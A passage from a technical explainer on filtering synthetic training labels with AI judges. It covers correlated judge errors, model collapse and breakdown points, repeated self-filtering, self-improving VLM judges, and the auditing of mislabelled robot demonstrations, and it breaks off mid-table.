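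A standard test of the judge could miss the problem. Suppose the developers test it on labels from an unrelated model, and only one in eight of that model's wrong labels is a misreading that the judge shares. They would measure ψ as 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1, which is 0.2. If they used this figure for their own pipeline, they would expect a residual error rate of 8.7% instead of 23.2%. To measure ψ correctly, they need people to check labels from their own generator.

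The two-thirds share in this example is an assumption. If only 500 of the 3,000 wrong labels were shared misreadings, the judge would keep 700 wrong pairs in total, and the residual error rate would be 10%.

### Why agreement between judges isn't enough

Developers sometimes check a judge by comparing its verdicts with another model's. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains AI agents to delegate tasks while granting only the necessary access to files and tools. One model, GLM-5.2, invents the tasks, carries them out and judges the results. It passed 2,871 of 4,413 trajectories, or 65%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached the same overall verdict on 91 of 100 randomly sampled trajectories.

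The paper concludes that the filtering decisions don't depend much on which of the two models judges, and the result supports this. The models agreed on 91 of 100 trajectories, compared with about 55 if each had passed 65% at random. One judge must be wrong in each of the nine disagreements, but without human verdicts we can't tell whether both were right or both were wrong when they agreed.

The paper also found that replacing the judge's selections with random ones made the trained agents perform worse. This is evidence that the judge accepts correct trajectories more often than wrong ones. It doesn't show that the error rate is low, since data with 23.2% wrong pairs is also better than data with 30%.

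Judges that agree more often can filter worse. Suppose the pipeline in the example adds a second judge and keeps only pairs that both accept. A related judge has the same acceptance rates as the first. An unrelated judge accepts 90% of correct pairs and 10% of all wrong ones, because it doesn't share the misreadings. Within each type of pair, the two judges' verdicts are independent.

| Second judge | Agreement with the first | Correct pairs kept | Wrong pairs kept | Residual error |
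|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 82% | 5,670 | 1,630 | 22.3% |
| Unrelated | 69% | 5,670 | 190 | 3.2% |

The related judge agrees with the labels more often than the unrelated judge does because it accepts the labeling model's misreadings. It removes hundreds of correct pairs and barely lowers the error rate. Most of the unrelated judge's additional disagreements are over labels that should be removed.

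Measurements on larger panels show how much evidence this kind of dependence removes. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, a common formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The same formula gives about 1.4 for the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested.

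Kohli's judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, these unanimous verdicts would be right 99.99% of the time, but only 90.9% were. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people and the sample deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. Shared difficulty explained little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

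A majority vote can also overrule a judge that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

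## Whether a model can improve by filtering its own data

A judge that shares some of the generator's mistakes still catches others. A model might therefore improve by labelling recordings, discarding the labels it rejects and training on the rest. The argument for this *self-filtering* has three steps:

1. Judging a label is easier than writing one.
2. The model therefore rejects its wrong labels more often than its correct ones.
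3. Training on the labels it keeps therefore works better than training on all of them.

Training on unfiltered synthetic data can cause *model collapse*, a decline in performance that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models, often over several generations. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses the term whenever a model trained on synthetic data performs worse than the model that generated the data.

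### Is judging easier than writing?

*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a model detecting some of its own mistakes. When LLaVA-1.5, an early open VLM, described a photograph in detail, it mentioned a clock on the wall that wasn't there. In a larger test, the model checked its own captions against the images, and the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%. Invented objects fell from 14.3% to 9.3% of all objects mentioned, but most of them remained. The paper attributes the improvement to the model's tendency to continue a long description with whatever usually comes next, whereas a question about one object directs it to the image.

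Narrower questions seem to help. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, compared three ways for a model to find answers to questions about images without human help. Human raters then checked the answers to 500 questions:

| Source of the answer | Questions kept | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Most common of five attempts | 92.0% | 76.4% |
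| One of the five attempts, approved by the model as judge | 90.8% | 82.2% |
| Computed by a program, with the model checking each fact | 76.0% | 94.4% |

In the last method, the model turns the image into a structured record, such as a list of objects or the table behind a chart. A fixed program writes a question from the record and computes the answer. The model then separately confirms each fact the program used, such as the colour of a mug.

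The higher accuracy can't all be due to the narrow questions, because this method also leaves the calculation to a program and discards more questions. A closer comparison shows a smaller benefit. The researchers used the model's checks to select training examples for the part of the system that writes the records. Checking each fact separately led to 96.1% correct answers, against 94.0% when the model approved or rejected whole records. For a robot clip, the equivalent would be to ask whether the gripper holds a bottle and whether the bottle ends up in the box, rather than for a score from 1 to 5.

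Heakl and colleagues also tested whether a checker misses mistakes that it would make itself. It rejected 244 of 247 facts in which they had changed a number or a name, but these weren't mistakes the model had made. Four other models also checked facts that the model had accepted from its own records. At least two of the four rejected 26.7% of the arrows in diagrams and 8.3% of the chart values, but none of the claims that an object was present. The other models can also be wrong, so these figures show possible errors rather than an error rate. They suggest that a model is better at checking whether a bottle is in the picture than at checking how things relate to each other, and telling a lift from a placement is closer to the second task.

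Feng and colleagues trained a model that couldn't pick out its own good answers at all. The model was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and its task was to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, and ordinary software can compute them exactly. For each matrix, the transformer either gave a single answer or generated 50 candidates and selected the one it had assigned the highest probability.

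| Allowed error | Single answer correct | Best of 50 candidates correct | Model's own choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.9% | 90.4% | 65.9% |
| 1% | 20.2% | 60.4% | 19.2% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 22.9% | 2.4% |

With an allowed error of 1%, the model produced a correct answer three times as often as it selected a correct one. The answer it selected was no better than the single answer because both relied on the same probabilities. DIAL also used the same calculation to select its labels and to grade them. A VLM that answers a new question about a clip may do better, because the question can draw on knowledge that the model didn't use when it wrote the label.

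### The breakdown point

Filtering works only if the judge accepts correct labels more often (φ) than wrong ones (ψ). The two rates were far apart for GPT-4o on WebArena trajectories, at about 0.89 and 0.24, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro on one set of exercise videos they differed by only 0.03. Feng and colleagues calculate how large the generator's error rate $p$ can be before a given filter fails. They call this limit the *breakdown point*:

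$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\varphi}$$

Their theorem covers a model that sorts inputs into two classes, such as lifts and placements, and trains on unlimited filtered data. The model always makes the same choice as the best possible classifier if $p$ is below $p_\star$, and always the opposite choice if $p$ is above it.

The switch is sudden because the breakdown point is the error rate at which exactly half of the kept labels are wrong. Under the odds formula for the residual error rate, this happens when $\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\psi}{\varphi} = 1$. With two classes, every wrong label is evidence for the other class. Random errors average out as the data grow, so the model learns the more common label, however small its majority.

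| Filter | φ | ψ | Breakdown point | Residual error if 30% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Judge from the first running example | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 8.7% |
| Judge that shares two thirds of the errors | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 23.2% |
| Perfect judge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

An error rate of 30% is below the breakdown point in every row, including the one without a filter, so the theorem predicts a perfect model with or without filtering. In this idealised setting, filtering matters only when more than half of the labels are wrong. This was the case for the WebArena trajectories, 62% of which were failures. At that error rate, a filter with a breakdown point of 0.82 would succeed, but one with 0.59 would fail.

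The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The two classes must be equally common, the inputs must form two bell-shaped clouds or something mathematically similar, and the model must separate them with a straight boundary. The filter must also judge each example independently and have the same acceptance rates for both classes. With limited data, accuracy changes gradually instead of jumping from 0% to 100%.

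Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that the theorem treats synthetic errors as independent noise added to the labels. A real generator's errors depend on the input. Suppose it mislabels 30% of all clips, but labels 70% of the lifts with an open box in view as "place". If the judge accepts correct and wrong labels for those lifts equally often, 70% of the kept labels for them will still be "place". A model that can tell these clips from the rest will learn the wrong label for them, even though the overall error rate is far below the breakdown point.

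Simulations by Feng and colleagues point to a similar problem. They used a trained classifier to generate the labels and limited the amount of data. With the weakest of their three judges, a model trained on about 10,000 examples did better than models trained on more, which suggests that not all the errors averaged out.

### What Llama-2 gained from selecting its own summaries

To test the theory on larger models, Feng and colleagues trained new transformers on the eigenvalues the first one had generated. Without a filter, the new models were worse than the generator even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on. With a perfect judge, which compared each answer with the true eigenvalues, accuracy nearly doubled.

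Feng and colleagues also deliberately made the judge worse, so that it kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new models began to outperform the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65. They describe this as close to the generator's error rate, but the generator's single answers were wrong about 80% of the time at the 1% tolerance, so the theorem predicts that improvement should begin at 0.80. At 0.65, the filter keeps 54% of the wrong answers, which make up about two thirds of the training data. The theorem is probably too pessimistic here because wrong eigenvalues can be too high or too low and partly cancel out, while wrong labels in a two-class problem all push towards the same wrong class.

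The generator benefited less from selected data than a new model did. After training on a million examples, each selected from 50 candidates, the new model reached 84.0% accuracy at the 2% tolerance, and the generator reached 74.1%. When the generator trained on its own single answers instead, its accuracy fell from 66% to 61.6%.

The second experiment involved real self-filtering. The researchers trained Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries. It then wrote summaries for all the articles. Three judges each selected the best 12.5%, 25% or 50% of these, and new copies of Llama-2 trained on the selections:

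- A perfect judge, which compared the summaries with the human-written ones, gave the best results. Its top 12.5% even produced a better model than the complete set of human summaries.
- Llama-2, selecting the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, produced a model that was better than the original generator.
- Llama-3, a stronger model that wrote better summaries itself, did about as well as random selection.

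The breakdown points predicted this order. Summaries are rarely just right or wrong, so Feng and colleagues calculated the points by giving partial credit. For example, they counted a summary with a similarity score of 0.3 as 30% correct. On this measure, Llama-3 was worse than Llama-2 at judging Llama-2's summaries, even though it writes better summaries itself.

Filtering its own data helped Llama-2 but not the eigenvalue model, and Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model was choosing between. The eigenvalue model had to find the best of several answers to the same problem. Llama-2 chose among pairs of articles and summaries, from a pool eight times as large as its original training set. It could favour articles that were easy to summarise, and these made good training examples. The improvement therefore doesn't show that Llama-2 could tell a good summary of an article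 from a bad one.

A VLM that filters a large pool of its own labels may keep clips of a gripper lifting a single bottle from an empty table and discard cluttered scenes. The kept labels would be more accurate on average, and a model trained on them might do better on ordinary tests. But that model would have fewer examples of the scenes the VLM most often mislabelled.

### Where repeated rounds lead

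If one round of filtering improves the model, the improved model can generate the next batch of data. Yi and colleagues analyse repeated rounds of this process in a linear regression, $y = x^\top\theta^\star + \xi$, where $\theta^\star$ is the vector of true parameters and $\xi$ is random noise. The first estimate, $\hat\theta^0$, comes from a small set of real data. In each round, the current model generates data, a judge filters them, and the next estimate comes from the data that remain.

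The judge has its own estimate of the parameters, $\theta_c$, and accepts a data point if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\,\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

A smaller $r$ makes the judge stricter, and $\sigma_c$ allows for ordinary noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the judge's bias. The judge outputs only whether it accepts each data point, not its estimate.

Yi and colleagues split the expected squared error after one round into three parts:

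- *Synthetic variance* comes from randomness in the generated data and shrinks as the data grow.
- *Verification variance* is what remains of the random error in the first estimate. Filtering reduces it by rejecting data that are far from the judge's estimate.
- *Verification bias* comes from the judge's own error, which pulls the model in the wrong direction. It enters the total as a square.

Whether filtering with a given judge helps can depend on how accurate the generator already is. Suppose a model estimates one parameter whose true value is 10. Its first estimate is right on average but has a variance of 9. The judge's estimate is 9, and each round of filtering halves the distance between the model's estimate and the judge's. With plenty of synthetic data, one round reduces the variance to 9/4, or 2.25. It also moves the average estimate to 9.5, which adds a squared bias of 0.25. The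 expected squared error therefore falls from 9 to 2.5. If the first estimate had a variance of only 0.2, the error would instead rise from 0.2 to 0.3, because the added squared bias would exceed the reduction in variance.

Over many rounds, the judge's estimate takes over. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's estimate and the judge's after $k$ rounds. For some constant $\rho$ below 1,

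$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + d\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}} + \frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-2}} + \dots + \frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, and $n_j$ the amount of filtered data per parameter in round $j$. The first term shrinks with every round, and the second vanishes if the amount of data keeps growing. The model therefore converges to $\theta_c$, not to the truth. If the first estimate in the example happens to be 13, the rounds proceed as follows:

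| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 13 | 11 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.25 | 9 |
| Error | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The model improves for two rounds and then gets worse, though it ends up better than it started. A stricter judge that removed three quarters of the remaining distance to 9 each round would bring the estimate to 10 after one round and 9.25 after two, but the limit would still be 9. If the first estimate had been 10.5, repeated filtering would eventually have doubled the error.

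In this setting, self-filtering doesn't improve the model if the judge and the generator have the same estimate. For example, if both estimates start at 13, the model stays at 13. The model can improve only if it judges more accurately than it generates, and only up to the accuracy of its judgments.

In simulations with a biased judge, the estimates converged to the judge's estimate over 60 rounds, and they converged faster when the judge was stricter. With an unbiased judge, filtered retraining consistently did better than unfiltered retraining.

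The researchers then tested an image generator that had learned to draw handwritten digits from only 500 real images. A separate network, the judge, was trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones and kept the most realistic 10% of the images for each digit. The researchers measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, the FID improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best after 40 rounds of retraining. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker judges, the generator improved less or got worse, and when it was retrained without a judge, it got much worse.

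The judge in this experiment had trained on up to 120 times as many real images as the generator, so the result shows how well a judge can pass knowledge to a generator, not whether a generator can improve by itself. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the judge rejecting too many of the digits that were hard to draw.

In Yi and colleagues' text experiment, SmolLM2, a small language model, wrote news summaries over 15 rounds. With filtering, its scores improved at first and then stabilised, while the unfiltered version fluctuated around its starting score. But the judge selected summaries by comparing them with human-written ones, so this wasn't self-filtering either. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the judge is wrong. The evidence for convergence to a wrong estimate comes mainly from the regression, which has a single set of true parameters. Yi and colleagues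 acknowledge that language may have no single true model.

### Why a perfect judge may teach little

Even a judge that is never wrong can select unhelpful data. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also study linear regression, but their judge compares each generated answer with the true value and accepts it if the difference is at most $\delta$. That difference has two parts:

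$$\text{error of the generated answer} = \text{error of the model's prediction} + \text{random generation noise}$$

The noise corresponds roughly to a language model's temperature, which controls how varied its answers are. Suppose two inputs both have a true value of 10, and the judge accepts answers from 9 to 11. The model predicts 10 for the first input, which is correct, and 13 for the second.

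| Standard deviation of the noise | Accepted where the model predicts 10 | Accepted where it predicts 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 26% | 16% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.6% |

With little noise, almost all the accepted examples come from inputs the model already gets right, so it learns very little. With moderate noise, the model sometimes produces a correct answer by chance where its prediction without noise would be wrong. The judge keeps these answers, and training on them corrects the model. With a lot of noise, the accepted examples are split equally between inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong, but the judge accepts few answers. Sheen and Zhou prove that an intermediate amount of noise can therefore give the lowest error.

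If training updates the whole model and the threshold $\delta$ is small compared with the noise $\tilde\sigma$, the error inherited from the original model shrinks in proportion to $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$. Halving the threshold cuts this error by a factor of about 16, provided enough examples still pass and the noise is large enough to offset the model's errors. Each round of filtering and training shrinks the inherited error by a constant factor, until only the error from limited sampling remains. If the threshold is large compared with the noise, the error shrinks slowly because the filter rejects too few examples.

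Stricter filtering can increase the error when training updates only part of the model. Mistakes in the frozen part act like extra noise for the part that changes, and a stricter filter leaves fewer examples to average that noise out. As the filter gets stricter, the error first falls and then rises. Partial updates are common. Heakl and colleagues, for example, train their system without changing the component that processes images, so filtering the system's own data can't directly repair errors in that component.

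An experiment with real data showed the same effects. A linear model predicted human ratings, from 0 to 5, of how similar two sentences are, and the filter compared generated scores with human ones. Medium thresholds and medium noise worked best. When Sheen and Zhou kept the number of accepted examples fixed, a tight threshold worked best, again with medium noise. Tight thresholds therefore did worse in the first comparison partly because they left less data.

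The filter in Yi and colleagues' analysis can't change the mix of inputs in this way, because their method keeps the same number of examples for each input. Sheen and Zhou let the mix change, which is closer to a pipeline that discards every clip it can't label well.

### A VLM judge that learns from its own preferences

If the judge limits how far self-filtering can go, improving the judge without outside help would raise that limit. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, tried this with Llama-3.2-11B, a VLM from Meta. The model first created pairs of better and worse answers to questions about images:

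- For captions and other long answers, it wrote a description and then put deliberate errors into another one, for example by changing an object's colour or position. The unaltered version counted as better.
- For questions with short answers, it answered 16 times. The most common answer counted as better if it appeared at least five times, and a randomly chosen different answer counted as worse.

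The model then judged each pair in both orders and explained its choice. The researchers kept the explanations only if the model chose the supposedly better answer both times. They trained the model on these explanations and repeated the process. They tested each version on two benchmarks with preferences verified by people or, in part, by other AI models.

| Training rounds | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
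|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.519 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.539 |

On VL-RewardBench, the trained judge matched the much larger Llama-3.2-90B, which scored 0.539. The judge improved without human labels, but both benchmarks involve picking the better of two answers, so random choices would score about 0.5. The original judge scored lower than that on VL-RewardBench, so some of the gain may come from removing a systematic fault.

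The gains were uneven. Detection of invented details, a type of error the model had practised on, rose from 0.304 to 0.514 on VL-RewardBench. Accuracy on safety questions barely changed, and the training data contained no deliberately harmful answers. Accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on a set of captions for unusually varied images.

This method can't easily teach a judge about mistakes it doesn't already detect. Suppose the model's original caption says a bottle is being put down when it is being lifted. The altered version may change the bottle's colour, but the original still counts as better, so the judge learns to prefer the correct colour and also to accept the wrong verb.

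Lin and colleagues also replaced the majority answers with correct answers from the datasets, and the judge then did worse on questions about reasoning and image content. Much of the gap came from the amount of data, because the judge agreed with the majority answers more often than with the correct ones and so kept more examples. Some of the gap remained when the researchers used equal amounts of data. They suggest that a judge can choose the correct answer for bad reasons. But the judge would also agree with the majority more often if it made the same mistakes.

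### Where the optimistic and cautious readings differ

The most optimistic result is a theorem by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They show that errors grow exponentially over repeated rounds unless training includes enough real data, but that a model can prevent this growth by filtering its output with its own confidence scores. This doesn't contradict the eigenvalue experiment, in which the model's confidence was no help in choosing an answer, because preventing collapse only requires that errors stay within limits. A model that mislabels 30% of clips in every round has avoided collapse without improving.

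Experiments with repeated rounds have had mixed results. In two earlier systems that trained on their own majority answers, the accuracy of those answers fell over three rounds, from 72% to 61% in VisPlay and from 79% to 63% in R-Zero. The models did not necessarily get worse, since VisPlay rewards its question-writing component for producing questions the model is unsure about. But as the questions get harder each round, more wrong answers pass the filter. Heakl and colleagues' system, in which programs compute the answers, kept improving. Its average gain on ten benchmarks was 3.18 points after one round, 3.41 after two and 3.84 after three.

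Only part of that gain came from filtering, which added one or two points at each stage. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 59.2 before any training, and 58.0 after training on questions from records that an untrained copy had written. When that copy was first trained on a random selection of its own records, the model's score rose to 61.5. Selecting the records by checking each fact raised the score to 62.4. In a separate test, dropping the fact check on the finished questions lowered the score from 62.4 to 60.9.

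Both readings accept that a good outside judge improves a model. They differ on what happens to the wrong labels that get past a model's own judge. Suppose that each new model reproduces the errors in its training data at the same rate, and that the judge stays the same. In the running example, 30% of the first labels are wrong:

| Round | Residual error, no shared misreadings | Labels accepted | Residual error, two thirds shared | Labels accepted |
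|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 69% | 23.2% | 82% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 84% | 22.3% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 89% | 22.2% | 90% |

If the judge is equally likely to catch any wrong label, three rounds of filtering remove almost all of them. If it accepts shared misreadings as readily as correct labels, filtering never changes their ratio, and the error rate stays at about 22%. The judge's acceptance rate rises towards 90% in both cases, and is higher in every round for the pipeline that has stopped improving.

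## How wrong labels change the model trained on them

The effect of wrong labels depends on where the errors are and how training uses the labels. If 10% of the labels that survive filtering are wrong, a model trained on them may fetch a bowl nearly every time someone asks for a mug, or it may do almost as well as a model trained on perfect labels.

### Scattered and concentrated errors

A *random* error varies unpredictably between examples, while a *systematic* error recurs consistently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives an example of systematic error in which a language model keeps misclassifying certain topics.

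Suppose a robot dataset has 10,000 clips of a table with eight objects on it. Each clip is labeled with one of eight instructions, such as "pick up mug", and each instruction is used for 1,250 clips. Suppose also that 1,000 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 125 of the "pick up mug" clips show the gripper picking up something else, roughly 18 for each of the other seven objects. But if the VLM that wrote the labels often mislabels a bowl as a mug, 1,000 of the 1,250 "pick up mug" clips may show the gripper picking up the bowl, which would account for all the errors.

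| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong labels for "pick up mug" | 10% | 80% |
| Policy that copies the recorded frequencies: success on all objects | 90% | 90% |
| Same policy: success on the mug | 90% | 20% |
| Policy that takes the commonest action: success on all objects | 100% | 87.5% |
| Same policy: success on the mug | 100% | 0% |

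A policy that copies the recorded frequencies succeeds 90% of the time in both cases, so the problem with the mug doesn't show up in its average success rate. A policy that always takes the most common action is unaffected by scattered errors, but it never picks up the mug if the errors are concentrated there. More clips from the same labelling model wouldn't help, because the error rate for the mug would stay far above the 50% breakdown point for unfiltered data.

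Scattered errors can still do harm. A policy that averages the recorded motions drifts slightly off course if 10% of them lead to the wrong place, although errors in seven different directions partly cancel out.

Models' labelling mistakes look more like the concentrated kind. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared two sets of labels for a text dataset, one from Llama-3-70B and one with artificial noise at a similar overall rate. Llama's accuracy varied more from class to class, and it tended to confuse related classes. In *InstructVLA* (2025), GPT-4o described robot clips from three images each and did noticeably worse than people unless it also received the human-written instruction. In one clip it mistook the robot's arm for a bread roll, and in another it reversed the order of the actions.

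Models trained on such labels can inherit the pattern of errors. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) trained small text classifiers on labels from larger language models. On an e-commerce dataset, a classifier trained on the labels of a 3-billion-parameter model was right 66.05% of the time, compared with 96.26% when trained on the correct labels. On two other datasets, the labelling model and the classifier were both weak on the rarer classes. Accuracy also stopped improving sooner than with correct labels as the training data grew, as one would expect if the errors don't average out.

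### Finding mismatched robot demonstrations

Holk and colleagues tested how wrong instructions affect robot policies. They changed 30% of the instructions in LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated manipulation tasks, in two ways. To imitate confusion between similar tasks, they selected demonstrations that closely resembled those of another task and gave them that task's instruction. To imitate systematic errors, they divided each task's demonstrations into five clusters, chose one cluster and changed a fixed fraction of its instructions.

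The auditing method *Multimodal Probabilistic Fusion* (MMPF) checks each label against the labels of similar clips. Its evidence comes from a head camera, a wrist camera and the robot's record of its positions and actions.

1. For each source, a neural network converts the clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips have similar numbers. The networks don't receive the labels.
2. MMPF finds the 30 most similar clips and counts their labels, giving closer clips more weight. It also measures how close the clip is to the average of all clips with each label. Together, these two measurements give a probability for each label.
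3. MMPF combines the three sources, giving more weight to those that clearly favour one label.
4. If the most probable label differs from the existing one, MMPF flags the clip and proposes the more probable label.

If $p_m(y)$ is the probability that source $m$ assigns to label $y$, $C$ is the number of possible labels and $H$ is entropy, the combination is

$$\log p(y) = \sum_m r_m \log p_m(y) + \text{constant}, \qquad r_m = 1 - \frac{H(p_m)}{\log C}$$

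The weight $r_m$ is 0 if the source finds every label equally likely and 1 if it is certain. Take the clip of a gripper lifting a bottle with the label "place bottle in box", and suppose that these are the only two possible labels and that the arm blocks the head camera's view:

| Source | "Pick up bottle" | "Place bottle in box" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head camera | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Wrist camera | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
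| Robot state | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Combined | 0.83 | 0.17 | |

The head camera slightly favours the wrong label but has almost no influence, so MMPF flags the clip and proposes "pick up bottle".

In simulation, MMPF proposed the correct label for every mislabelled clip it detected. Conditions were favourable because the tasks were easy to tell apart and the researchers had placed the errors using the same video representation that MMPF relies on. On two real-robot datasets with random errors, 97.9% and 94.9% of the corrections were right. The method depends on similar clips being mostly labelled correctly. If a VLM has labelled nearly all lifts as placements, the clips similar to a mislabelled lift will support the wrong label.

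Holk and colleagues then removed the flagged clips and trained policies on the rest, three times for each condition with different random seeds. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Test | No filtering | After removal with MMPF |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% (51–67) | 77.5% (72–83) |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% (58–82) | 76.7% (63–91) |
| LIBERO-10 | 51.0% (42–60) | 51.2% (40–62) |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% (76–97) | 83.2% (79–88) |
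| CF-Object | 15.0% (6–24) | 30.9% (26–36) |

Removing the flagged clips clearly helped on LIBERO-Goal and on CF-Object, a version of LIBERO-Object with changed instructions. The other differences are well within the margin of error. On CF-Object, two older auditing methods did about as well as MMPF, at 30.8% and 29.5%, so the benefit there came from removing wrong labels rather than from anything specific to MMPF. Auditing with a method called LEMoN cut success on LIBERO-10 from 51.0% to 17.0%, which shows that an audit can do more harm than the errors it targets.

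The table has no row for policies trained on the original, correct labels, so we can't tell how much of the damage the audit repaired. It also doesn't separate the two error patterns, so we can't tell whether clustered errors do more harm than the same number of errors elsewhere. The researchers injected the errors themselves, and a VLM's own mistakes could be harder to find.

### Why ordinary tests hide the damage

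With 30% of the labels wrong, the policy trained on unfiltered labels still succeeded 86.2% of the time on LIBERO-Object. This is probably because each scene in this test has its own task, so the policy can infer the task from the scene without the instruction.

Suppose 100 training clips show a robot's gripper picking up a can of soup in the same scene, but 30 of them have a wrong label such as "pick up milk". Training then favours a policy that picks up the soup in this scene whatever the instruction. The policy would still pass an ordinary test, which pairs the scene with "pick up soup".

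In LIBERO-Goal, all tasks share one scene, so the policy can't use the scene to work out what an instruction means. If 30 of the 100 clips labelled "open drawer" show other tasks, the wrong labels affect the policy's behaviour in an ordinary test too.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how much policies depend on the instruction by taking it away. These policies had been through LIBERO's standard training:

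| Policy | LIBERO-Object, with instruction | Without | LIBERO-Goal, with instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 56.6% | 98.0% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 98.8% | 26.8% | 95.8% | 3.4% |

The instruction made almost no difference to OpenVLA-OFT's performance on LIBERO-Object, so a high score on that test is poor evidence that a policy has learned what instructions mean.

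CF-Object, which Holk and colleagues rebuilt from Fang and colleagues' design, removes the shortcut by keeping the soup scene but asking for the milk. Without filtering, their policy grasped the requested object in 28.3% of trials and the scene's usual object in 40.3%. After the audit, it grasped the requested object in 41.4% and the usual one in 14.3%. The audited policy was much less likely to fall back on the familiar task, although it scored no better on the ordinary test.

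Even with perfect labels, training does little to make a policy use the instruction if each scene has only one task, as at the corridor junction in *CAST*. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 new instructions in familiar scenes, it carried them out 13.2% of the time and did the old task 60.9% of the time. Removing the old task's object from one set of scenes raised the three policies' average success rate from 20% to 40%. Some of the failures on CF-Object would probably have remained with perfect labels, which is why the missing comparison matters.

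### Removing clips or correcting their labels

On real robots, Holk and colleagues compared deleting mislabelled clips with relabelling them. Their first dataset had 1,260 demonstrations in which a robot turned its attention to a mug or a sheet of paper, moved to it, picked it up or put it down. They changed 30% of the labels at random and trained π0.5 on three versions of the data:

| Stage | No filtering | Flagged clips removed | Flagged clips relabelled |
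|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the object | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Move to it | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick it up | 65% | 75% | 95% |
| Place it | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| All stages | 73.8% | 78.8% | 90.0% |

Discarding every mislabelled clip would remove about 380 demonstrations. The remaining clips were evidently enough for the simpler stages, but placing is harder to control, and the researchers suggest the policy needed the discarded motions.

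This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for placing is weak. Each stage's percentage comes from 20 trials, so the three placing results correspond to 10, 8 and 13 successes. Over all 80 trials, the 95% intervals are 63% to 82% without filtering, 69% to 86% with removal and 81% to 95% with relabelling. The evidence that relabelling is better than no filtering is fairly strong, but the small gain from removal could be due to chance.

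Relabelling works only if the new labels are right. On a second dataset, with bottles and mugs, MMPF's corrections raised the success rate from 62.5% to 77.5%. Confident Learning, an older method that uses a trained classifier to detect label errors, proposed the right label for only 67.2% of the errors it found, and the success rate with its corrections was 60.0%. Each success rate comes from 40 trials.

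### Language as an extra signal in imitation learning

In the experiments so far, the policy receives the label as its instruction. Wrong labels can do less damage when they only supplement a more reliable signal.

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains policies to imitate expert actions and adds written comments on each step. A comment describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how the movement should change. A small language model first learns which comments go with which actions. Training then penalizes the policy if this model gives the expert's comment a lower probability for the policy's action than for the expert's action.

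In one task, a simulated arm had to put a lid on a box. Each result is an average over five training runs:

| Comments used in training | Success |
|---|---|
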